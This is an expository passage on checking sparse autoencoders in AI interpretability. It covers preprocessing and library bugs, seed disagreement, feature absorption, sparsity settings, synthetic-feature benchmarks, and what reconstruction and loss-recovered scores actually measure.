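A correctly coded surrogate still gives wrong results if its users prepare the activations differently from how its trainers did. Anthropic multiplies all activations by one constant so that their average length is $\sqrt{n}$, or 48 for vectors of 2,304 numbers. Anyone who feeds in unscaled activations gets the wrong latents, unless the trainers built the constant into the weights.

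Token handling matters as much. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs without the marker that opens each text and discard activations more than ten times the reference length. They extract activations in bfloat16 for two networks and in a more precise format for a third. A user who includes the opening marker is testing these SAEs outside their stated problem. One safeguard is to save a few prompts with their activations and latents at the end of training, and to require the analysis software to reproduce those activations and latents.

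Training at lower precision saves memory but is another possible source of error. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, written by chanind-goodfire for the interpretability company Goodfire, compared eleven precision recipes on one layer each of two small language models. Low precision worked well unless it was also used for the optimiser state, the running record used to calculate the next training step.

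### Faults that developers have documented

Many interpretability researchers run networks in TransformerLens, a library that makes activations easy to read and overwrite. Its first two major versions rebuilt every supported network inside one common implementation, and the maintainers later called any divergence from the standard HuggingFace version "a latent source of bugs". One release corrected strange outputs from Bloom models, which appeared when the library reused stored results from earlier tokens. It also fixed a conflict between that store and the mask that controls which tokens the network attends to, and stopped adding an opening marker to Bloom prompts by default. Researchers who had used the affected settings were studying a program that behaved differently from the original network. A surrogate could have matched that program perfectly and passed every test of its own code,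 yet still differed from the original network. Version 3.0 keeps the original weights by default, so that its outputs and activations match HuggingFace's.

The SAELens library (2025) received two fixes on one day in October 2025. Its example notebooks had read the setting that controls the opening marker from the wrong place, so they could prepare text differently from the training run. Its evaluation function had also used different defaults when called from Python than from the command line, so the same SAE could get two different scores.

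Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a bug in the code for ghost grads, a method that gives an extra training signal to "dead" latents, which have stopped activating. The code marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so all of them received the signal. When the team removed the bug, the training loss got worse. Anyone judging the code by its loss would have kept the bug, even though the code was running a different algorithm from the one the team had specified.

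Specifications can contain errors too. An early version of Anthropic's 2025 note gave the range for the decoder's random starting weights as $\pm 1/n$ instead of $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$. For vectors of 2,304 numbers, the misprint makes the starting weights 48 times too small. Code that matched the printed formula would therefore have differed from the method Anthropic used.

### Manufactured solutions

The tests above check single operations. To test a whole program, engineers can use the method of manufactured solutions from the first section. Take the falling ball with air resistance, whose speed follows $dv/dt = 10 - v^2/40$. The engineer picks any convenient solution, say $v = 10t^2$, and puts it into the equation. The left side becomes $20t$ and the right side $10 - 2.5t^4$. They differ by $20t - 10 + 2.5t^4$, so the engineer adds that term to the right side:

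$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 10 - \frac{v^2}{40} + \left(20t - 10 + 2.5t^4\right).$$

As the time step shrinks, a correct program's result for the speed after one second must approach the chosen solution's value of 10. The simple stepping method from the first section gives 5.08, 7.64 and 8.86 with steps of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a second, so the error roughly halves each time. If the programmer had forgotten air resistance, the results would approach 10.5 instead.

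Oberkampf and Trucano rank manufactured solutions above all other benchmarks for code, including exact solutions of real problems, which often involve infinite series that are hard to compute. They advise choosing a solution that makes as many terms of the equation as possible nonzero, because a term that stays at zero goes untested. A failed test does not identify the fault, because a programming error is only one of the nine reasons they list why a program may converge more slowly than theory predicts.

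### Networks that contain a known circuit

Researchers can check a circuit-finding program by running it on a network built to carry out a known algorithm. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that produces such networks by turning human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. If the circuit-finding program fails to recover the algorithm, either the program's code or its method is at fault.

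Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and activations and no superposition (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *InterpBench*). A method could work on compiled networks and fail on ordinary ones, or the reverse. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits, 85 of them based on Tracr programs.

Gupta and colleagues started from an existing technique that uses interchange interventions during training. The technique replaces a value in the known program with the one from another input, makes the corresponding replacement in the network, and trains the network to produce the same output as the program. It never replaces components that correspond to nothing in the program, so these can take part in the computation undetected. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replaced those components and penalised any change in the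 output. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of replacement gave the right output every time on held-out inputs.

In a comparison of five circuit-finding methods on these 16 models, ACDC, which tests each connection by intervening on it, clearly did better than Subnetwork Probing, which relies on gradients. An earlier comparison on circuits that researchers had found by hand had not shown which of the two was better. Another gradient method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, did about as well as ACDC, but the simpler version without integrated gradients did badly. The ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Their gradients were unusually small, possibly because training had continued until the scores were perfect, and small gradients would put methods that rely on them at a disadvantage.

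The known circuits are also less certain than a manufactured solution, which satisfies its equation by construction. When Gupta and colleagues set components outside the circuits to zero, some outputs changed. They note that this may mean the circuits are not entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate SAEs, because each network performs only one task and has too few features. Tests of SAEs instead use artificial activations with planted features.

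### Has training converged?

Engineers can estimate the error of a coarse run by comparing it with a much finer run of the same program. Ghosh and colleagues made a similar comparison by varying the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and other language models, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million.

The answer depended on what they compared. Reconstruction was generally very close to the reference by 25 million activations, but the latents were not. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with one in the reference SAE and counted it as shared only if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the same partner. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

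| Activations used for training | Shared latents, ReLU SAE | Shared latents, BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

BatchTopK SAEs limit the number of active latents directly instead of penalising them. A researcher could stop early if they need only reconstructions, but not if they want to interpret individual latents. This is why the National Research Council considers solution verification useful only for a specified quantity of interest. The table may also overstate how well runs with independent starts agree. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the two runs had started from different random weights.

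In engineering, a sequence of refined calculations can show how much error remains, because theory gives the rate at which the error should shrink. Training has no such theory, because the loss is not convex. A convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, is flat only at its minimum, but an SAE's loss can be flat elsewhere. Suppose one latent has to reproduce the number 1, with loss $(1 - d \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(e))^2$, where $e$ is the encoder weight and $d$ the decoder weight. The minimum loss is 0, reached for instance at $e = d = 1$. But at $e = -1$ the latent is off and the loss is 1, and small changes to either weight do not change the loss, so training that reaches this point stays there.

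A flat loss curve can mean that training has finished or that it is stuck. Training from several starting points helps, because any run that ends with a lower loss proves that the others had not reached the minimum. The lowest loss found is only an upper limit on the true minimum, and the procedure doesn't supply a lower limit. Numerical error in engineering can be similarly hard to bound. The National Research Council reports that tight bounds exist for one class of linear equations but not for more complicated ones.

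### Unused latents

A latent that never activates may mean that training got stuck. In Anthropic's early wide SAEs, most latents activated extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. The team attributes this to the sparsity penalty, which suppressed the latents before they learned a useful decoder direction. Each time one activated, training pushed its weights down, until almost all its remaining encoder weight was on neurons that are weakly active on every input.

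Researchers have tried remedies for dead latents, including restarting them in new directions, ghost grads, and a small penalty on latents that do not activate. An April 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread reported that less than 1 percent of latents were dead at the end of training, so the team used neither restarts nor ghost grads.

The number of dead latents does not measure computing error, because with a sparsity penalty it can be optimal to leave a latent off if using it would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the reconstruction error. The count also depends on the sample. A latent that activates on average once in 100,000 tokens has a 92 percent chance of not activating in a sample of 8,192 tokens, and would then be counted as dead.

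### The one-pass encoder

Researchers can calculate the optimum for one part of the computation. If the dictionary is held fixed, finding the best code for an activation is a convex problem under the usual penalty on the sum of the latents. An SAE's encoder instead estimates the code in a single pass, which is much faster, and the resulting shortfall from the optimum is called the amortisation gap.

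The first section's example of three features 120 degrees apart shows why a gap can be unavoidable. Suppose the dictionary has exactly those directions. The first latent should be 1 when its own feature has strength 1, and adding either of the other features should not change it. Its encoder weights would therefore have to give 1 for the first direction and 0 for each of the others. No weights can do this, because the three directions add up to zero, so the responses to them must also add up to zero rather than 1. An encoder that gives the correct value for each feature on its own gives ½ and ½ when two are present at full strength, although a code of 1 and 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly.

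O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove more generally that when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together, no encoder of this form recovers every sparse code, even where recovery is mathematically possible. The theorem concerns recovery of all possible combinations of features, so an encoder may still do well on those a network actually produces.

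O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra layer inferred codes that correlated nearly 10 percent more strongly with the true codes than the standard encoder's did. Optimising each code separately did better still. On activations from the language model GPT-2, the extra layer reduced the normalised reconstruction error from 0.061 to 0.055, but left 22 percent of latents dead instead of 11. Optimising each code separately gave a higher error, 0.070, which they attribute to poor tuning. Each method also learned its own dictionary, so these figures do not isolate the gap for a real network.

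*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) gives two conditions for a zero gap, a sufficiently expressive encoder and sufficient training. In the previous section's three-way split, insufficient training counts as computing error. Insufficient expressiveness counts as class error if all admissible surrogates have one-pass encoders.

### When random seeds disagree

Two SAEs with the same data and settings can start from different random weights, depending on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP of the small language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but different seeds. By the matching rule that Ghosh and colleagues later adopted, the two SAEs shared only 42 percent of their latents. With nine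 seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. For larger SAEs on the language model Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with different seeds shared 30 percent of their latents.

The earlier paper *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training as robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that such results came from smaller SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, which also agreed better across seeds in their own tests. They also learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had started from the same seed. They think this probably helped another team match latents between neighbouring layers in that collection.

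Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the non-convex loss. The disagreement is computing error if the runs ended in different local optima that are worse than the best one, but the runs may instead have reached different solutions that are equally good. Suppose some activations lie evenly around a circle, and three latents cover it with directions 120 degrees apart. Rotating the encoder and decoder directions by 60 degrees leaves the loss unchanged. Each new direction then has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest original, so the matching rule would find no shared latents between two perfectly trained SAEs.

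There is evidence for both explanations. Longer training increased the overlap in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, as one would expect if the runs had not converged. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that this improvement has a limit. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and called a latent unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent of the other runs. As they increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8 percent. (This is a much stricter definition than failing to match in one other run, so the figure is not comparable with the 42 percent.)

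The unstable latents lay mostly in a smaller set of dimensions that was similar from run to run, as if each run had divided the same region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with planted features. Their SAEs reliably recovered 80 features that pointed in general directions, but not 20 that shared a single plane. They also built SAEs from latents that recurred across seeds, and after brief tuning these SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. Evidently, dictionaries with quite different latents can reconstruct activations about equally well.

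Poor convergence therefore probably explains much of the disagreement after short training, and ambiguity probably explains much of what remains after long training. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their experiments do not prove this for every unstable latent. A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues shows that two runs will end with the same dictionary if they have enough data, approach the optimum, and share an objective whose optima all contain the same directions. Disagreement between seeds therefore shows that at least one of these conditions has failed, but not which one. Comparing the final losses helps only when they differ, because the run with the higher loss then cannot have reached the minimum.

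More training or better optimisation can reduce computing error. If instead several dictionaries are equally good, researchers need an objective that chooses between them, or they should draw conclusions about the shared region rather than single latents.

Agreement between seeds does not prove correctness either, because all the runs use the same code and objective. The rarely active latents in Anthropic's SAEs had nearly the same encoder direction as one another, and Neel Nanda found that direction again with other seeds in his replication. Anthropic traced the shared direction to the way the encoder subtracts a fixed offset from its input.

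## Can a correctly trained dictionary still hold the wrong features?

Training can reach the exact minimum of its loss and still produce latents that don't match the network's features. When features tend to occur together, a dictionary that mixes them can have a lower loss than one that keeps them separate.

### An example with two features

Suppose a network represents two features as perpendicular directions of length 1. Direction $\mathbf{a}$ stands for "mentions a weapon" and $\mathbf{b}$ for "mentions a knife", so $\mathbf{b}$ never occurs without $\mathbf{a}$. Half the inputs produce the activation vector $\mathbf{a}$ and the other half produce $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$. An SAE with two latents could learn the true dictionary, with directions $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, or a merged dictionary, with directions $\mathbf{a}$ and $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})/\sqrt{2}$ (the $\sqrt{2}$ keeps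 the length at 1). The table gives the values of the latents and their sum, which the sparsity penalty pushes down.

| Input | True dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{a}$ | 1 and 0, sum 1 | 1 and 0, sum 1 |
| $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ | 1 and 1, sum 2 | 0 and $\sqrt{2}$, sum 1.41 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.21 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly, so only the sparsity penalty separates them, and it favours the merged one. No other dictionary with directions of length 1 can beat it, because the latents must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild. That length is 1 for $\mathbf{a}$ and $\sqrt{2}$ for $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$. (The example leaves out the decoder's fixed offset, which could supply $\mathbf{a}$ for free because every input contains it. If most inputs contained neither feature, the offset would not help.)

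An ordinary one-pass encoder can compute the merged code:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{x}\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})\big), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{b}\big).$$

On the input $\mathbf{a}$ these give 1 and 0. On $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ the two parts of $z_1$ cancel, and the result is 0 and $\sqrt{2}$.

The latent $z_1$ therefore detects "$\mathbf{a}$ without $\mathbf{b}$", although its decoder direction is exactly $\mathbf{a}$. A monitor that uses it to detect mentions of weapons misses every knife, and knives make up half the inputs that contain feature $\mathbf{a}$. The usual checks would not reveal this, because reconstruction is perfect, the direction is correct, and every text that activates the latent mentions a weapon. In the three-way split of risk from the second section, the error is entirely objective error, because training found the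 optimum and the set of admissible surrogates includes the true dictionary.

The merged dictionary could be another correct description, with the features "weapon other than a knife" and "knife". Both dictionaries reconstruct all the recorded activations, so choosing between them requires looking at how the rest of the network uses the vector. If a later layer responds equally strongly to the $\mathbf{a}$ component on both kinds of input, the network is using $\mathbf{a}$ as a feature, and no latent in the merged dictionary tracks it.

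### Feature absorption

The same thing happens in SAEs trained on language models. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named it feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. A latent seems to track a general feature but stays off in some cases, where a more specific latent takes over its direction. The researchers studied which letter a word starts with, because the right answer is always known. In a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S, but it stayed off for "short", and a latent for variants of "short" was active instead.

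This second latent pointed only slightly in the starts-with-S direction, about a fifth as much as the main latent did. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of that direction. The researchers then prompted the network for the word's first letter and set latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing the "short" latent hurt the correct answer far more than zeroing any other. After they removed its starts-with-S component, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The network was therefore using first-letter information that the SAE had stored in the "short" latent.

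Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another. They consider a family of SAEs in which a number $\delta$ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Every member of the family rebuilds the inputs perfectly. If $p$ is the share of inputs with only the general feature and $q$ the share with both, the average sum of the latents is

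$$p + (2-\delta)\,q,$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. With $p = q = \tfrac12$ it goes from 1.5 to 1. The final value is below the 1.21 of the example above because their proof lets the absorbing direction grow longer than 1. With the length fixed, the sum still falls all the way to complete absorption.

Absorption can occur even when the features don't form a strict hierarchy. In one experiment on artificial data, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time. The general latent had the value 1.00 when its feature occurred alone, but 0.67 when both features were present. A monitor with a threshold between those values would miss the second case. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty, because representing two features with one latent frees the other latent to represent something else.

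Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs that had more latents or were sparser. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent dominates. They also stopped at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to another token, and zeroing latents at the original word no longer changes the answer.

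### Sparsity set too low

Training an SAE requires choosing how sparse it should be, usually stated as its L0, the average number of latents active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE with a lower one learns the wrong features. Researchers often treat L0 instead as a free choice between sparser codes and better reconstruction.

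If only one latent may be active at a time on the two-feature data, the true dictionary has to leave out one feature whenever both occur. This gives a squared error of 1 on half the inputs, or 0.5 on average. The merged dictionary still reconstructs every input because it never uses two latents at once. Even a partial change reduces the average error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cut it to 0.25 by keeping one latent fixed at $\mathbf{b}$ and turning the other from $\mathbf{a}$ to halfway between the two directions.

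Their larger test used 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. A mixture could also include a feature with a minus sign if the features rarely occurred together. They suggest that a latent for French poetry, for example, might include a Harry Potter feature with a minus sign.

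To rule out the possibility that training had just got stuck, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a smaller test in which they started an SAE at the true dictionary, with an L0 of 1.8 instead of the correct 2. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary. They also prove that the true dictionary is not a local minimum when the L0 limit is too low. Suppose one latent is active while the limit shuts out another feature that is also present. Tilting the latent by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards that feature reduces the error in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the added error on other inputs grows only with $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the total error. The proof assumes an SAE without offsets, and the result implies mixing even between uncorrelated features. In the experiments, mixing appeared only between correlated features, perhaps because offsets can make up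 for the average effect of the others.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average similarity between decoder directions. On artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0, because latents that share a mixed-in feature point in more similar directions. Their estimate for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is 200 to 250, whereas most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also best at classifying text from a few latents. But the similarity curve can be nearly flat over a wide range, so they recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. In the first-letter study, however, single latents classified letters best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second. The best value also varied from letter to letter, so a single L0 may well be too low for some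 latents and too high for others.

### Comparing the loss with the loss at the truth

When an SAE fails a planted-feature test, researchers can find out whether the training run or the objective caused the failure by putting the planted dictionary into the SAE, calculating the training loss, and comparing it with the loss that training reached.

| Loss at the planted dictionary | What follows | What remains possible |
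|---|---|---|
| Lower than the trained loss | Training missed a better solution | The objective may prefer yet another wrong dictionary |
| Higher than the trained loss | The objective prefers a wrong dictionary | Training may also have stopped short of the optimum |
| Equal to the trained loss | The objective can't tell the two apart | A still lower loss may exist elsewhere |

If the true features give a lower loss than the trained dictionary, solution verification has failed. If they give a higher loss, the objective itself is wrong for finding features, and better optimisation could make the result worse.

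The comparison is fair only if the planted dictionary has a good encoder. If the features are perpendicular, the best code under a limit on active latents keeps the largest components. If they overlap, no rule that simple exists, so the researcher should hold the planted directions fixed and train an encoder for them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made this comparison for the 50-feature test. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the true dictionary 4.88, so the objective was at fault. They point out that plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, the field's standard comparison, would lead researchers to reject a perfect SAE in favour of a wrong one.

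Another of their experiments seems to show the opposite failure on the same data. They began training with an L0 of 2 and raised it gradually to the correct 11, but the SAE kept many of its mixed latents to the end. At an L0 of 11 the true dictionary reconstructs almost all of the data, so the objective no longer favours mixing, and the SAE was probably stuck in a local minimum. SAEs that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the true features. Raising the L0 of an SAE that was too sparse may therefore not repair it, so it is safer to train a new one or start from a higher L0.

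### Thousands of planted features

Most planted-feature tests use a few dozen features at most. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200, each a random direction in a space of only 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave the SAEs the correct settings for this data, 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average vector.

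When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents on each input, recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK SAEs, which limit only the average number over a batch, recovered 3. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Yet the three designs that missed nearly all the features still explained about 67 percent of the variance, which many researchers would consider reasonably good.

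Korznikov and colleagues then made the frequencies unequal, as they are in language. The most common features occurred in about one input in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other designs 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four designs, so it could not be used to tell a dictionary with 43 percent of the features from one with 7 percent. Rare features contribute so little to the average error that an SAE can leave them out and still reconstruct its inputs almost as well.

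Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. That could mean that under BatchTopK a wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the true one, or that the true one has the lower loss but training is less likely to find it. To test this, one could fix the 3,200 true directions in a BatchTopK SAE, train only the encoder, and see whether explained variance rises above 0.67, which would suggest that training is at fault.

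Results from training the same designs on a second data set give indirect evidence. At an L0 of 20, TopK had an explained variance of 0.90, and its latents had an average similarity of 0.64 to the true features. For BatchTopK, the figures were 0.80 and 0.32. TopK's codes have exactly 20 active latents per input, so they also satisfy BatchTopK's limit of 20 on average. A solution with about half the squared error and latents closer to the true features therefore existed within BatchTopK's limit, but training did not find it. This suggests that the problem was optimisation rather than the objective, but not conclusively, because BatchTopK selects its active latents by a different rule and might not reproduce TopK's codes exactly.

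### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) introduced that second data set in *SynthSAEBench* because they wanted a standard test with more of the complications of real networks. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "dog" can occur only with its parent, "animal", and never with a sibling such as "bird". Features are also weakly correlated, and a few are much more common than the rest.

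The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because the designers assume that real networks have more features than any SAE has latents. No SAE of this size can give each feature its own latent, so part of any shortfall is class error. The designers measure quality by treating each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and calculating its F1 score, which is 1 if there are no misses or false alarms. The best design, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct answers scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in a simple form and the SAEs failed to isolate it.

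Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. Their training requires the first few hundred latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first few thousand, which encourages general features to come first. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of all the designs but recovered the features poorly. They replace the one-pass encoder with a search that repeatedly picks the latent that best fits what is left of the activation and subtracts its contribution.

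Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions. Fewer dimensions make the features overlap more, which should make the task harder, and the other designs reconstructed less well. Matching Pursuit reconstructed better with fewer dimensions, but its latents got worse. The researchers conclude that it uses accidental overlaps between features to reduce reconstruction error. This complicates the previous section's case for better encoders, because a more powerful encoder also gives training more ways to fit the activations with the wrong dictionary.

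Applying the loss comparison here would first require choosing which 4,096 features to plant. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built a perfect SAE for this benchmark from the most common ones. Its encoder returns the true strength of each feature, which an ordinary encoder may be unable to compute, so a fair comparison would need a trained encoder instead.

### How far artificial data resembles real activations

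All these tests assume that activations are sums of feature directions. Some concepts in language models seem to be arranged in circles instead, and there may be other structures that nobody has thought of. Even if the assumption holds, nobody knows how many features a real network has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go. SynthSAEBench lists these gaps and recommends using its benchmark alongside tests on real networks.

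Some evidence suggests that the benchmark is realistic. It reproduces several patterns known from language models, including Matryoshka's combination of good latents and poor reconstruction, and the advantage of supervised classifiers. Its designers also chose the amount of overlap between features deliberately. A feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, roughly what a billion random directions would have in a network the size of Gemma-2-2B.

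The same calculation gives about 0.36 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that their test is easier than a realistic one would be because its features are independent. That is plausible as far as correlation goes, but their features overlap more than twice as much as those in SynthSAEBench, which may have caused some of the failures.

Success on artificial data doesn't necessarily carry over to real networks either. Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's near-perfect score as an artefact of their simple set-up, because on real activations TopK SAEs did not clearly outperform versions with partly random, frozen weights. SynthSAEBench describes its benchmark as a lower bound, because a method that fails when its own assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real network. Failure is therefore a good reason to distrust a method, provided the test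 is no harder than reality in some other respect. Passing shows only that the method works if real activations resemble the artificial ones.

A real network has no planted dictionary at which to evaluate the loss. Agreement between random seeds can't replace that test, since every successful run in the two-feature example would converge to the merged dictionary. Artificial data can show which mistakes an objective encourages, such as absorption, and researchers can then look for those mistakes in a real SAE, as Chanin and colleagues did with first letters. They could do this only because they already knew which feature to look for and knew the first letter of every word.

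## What do the usual quality scores show?

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by indirect scores. Most of these scores measure something narrower than whether latents match features, and partly random surrogates do surprisingly well on several of them.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

Explained variance compares an SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation vector, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

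$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}.$$

The score measures how well the SAE reproduces activations, and it falls below 0 if the reconstruction is worse than the average vector. It weights errors in every direction equally, whether or not the network uses that direction.

L0, the average number of active latents, describes the surrogate alone, not how it compares with the network. Researchers usually prefer the SAE with less reconstruction error at the same L0. But Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an SAE with a separate latent for every possible activation vector would reconstruct them all perfectly with an L0 of 1. It would reveal no structure because it would only be a lookup table.

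### Loss recovered

A more demanding test puts the reconstruction back into the network and measures how much worse the network predicts text. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers compare the loss with the SAE in place, $L_{\text{SAE}}$, to the network's normal loss, $L_{\text{orig}}$, and to its loss when zeros replace the activations, $L_{\text{zero}}$:

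$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

This is validation for one use, preserving the network's outputs on average. The percentage is easy to misread because zeros raise the loss so much. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 12.0 and the loss with the SAE is 2.2. The SAE has recovered $9.8/10$, or 98 percent. Suppose also that, for networks of this kind, ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by 0.2. The network with the SAE then predicts text only as well as a network trained with a tenth of the compute. If a less damaging baseline had raised the loss to 4.0 instead of 12.0, the same SAE would have scored 90 percent.

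These invented numbers are close to a real case from 2024. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, but with the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10 percent of the compute. They prefer to report the compute figure, though it is still an average and doesn't show which abilities got worse.

Loss recovered can also miss changes completely. Suppose the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.1. If the SAE swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, the loss is unchanged. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence detects the swap because it compares the whole distributions. It is $\sum P \ln(P/Q)$, where $P$ is the network's normal distribution and $Q$ is the distribution with the SAE in place. It is 0 when the two match and about 0.42 in this example.

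Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, also test whether the network needs the SAE's reconstruction to perform the task. They replace the reconstruction with the average reconstruction and keep the part of the activation that the SAE missed. If the network still performs the task well, the SAE has missed something that matters, even if the reconstruction alone is also enough for the task.

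### Errors in sensitive directions

Two reconstructions can be equally far from the original activation and still affect the output very differently. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing each activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random vector at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, the reconstructions changed the network's predictions far more than the random vectors did, with an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

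Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for the gap. SAEs with a sparsity penalty tend to produce vectors that are too short, but this didn't account for the gap. Errors building up over many tokens didn't explain it either, because the gap remained when Gurnee altered a single token. The size of the gap varied widely, with many reconstructions no worse than random errors and others far worse.

Gurnee did not find the cause, but some excess is unsurprising. A random error in GPT-2 small is spread over 768 dimensions, so only about 4 percent of its length typically falls along any one direction, and later layers may ignore most directions. An SAE that leaves out a feature makes an error exactly along a direction that the network uses. An SAE could therefore change the network's output more than a random error of the same size does, just by being incomplete.

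A later paper, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same contexts as smaller ones. The paper proposes that the predictable part includes features the SAE has not learned yet, while some of the rest is "introduced error" that the SAE itself creates. The evidence is that SAEs trained on the unpredictable part did worse and found fewer new features than those trained on the predictable part. If the proposal is right, adding latents will remove only part of the error.

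### Labels, probes and edits

Automated interpretability measures how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. Korznikov and colleagues show a language model up to 15 texts that strongly activate a latent and ask it for a description. A second model gets the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the latent, and has to pick out the ones that do. The score is its accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5. The score describes the surrogate and does not test whether the network uses the latent.

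The description can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that activated only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description covering every "stop" still scored well on an earlier version of the test, because random texts seldom contain the word and so rarely expose the mistake. The problem is worse in larger SAEs, whose latents are more specific.

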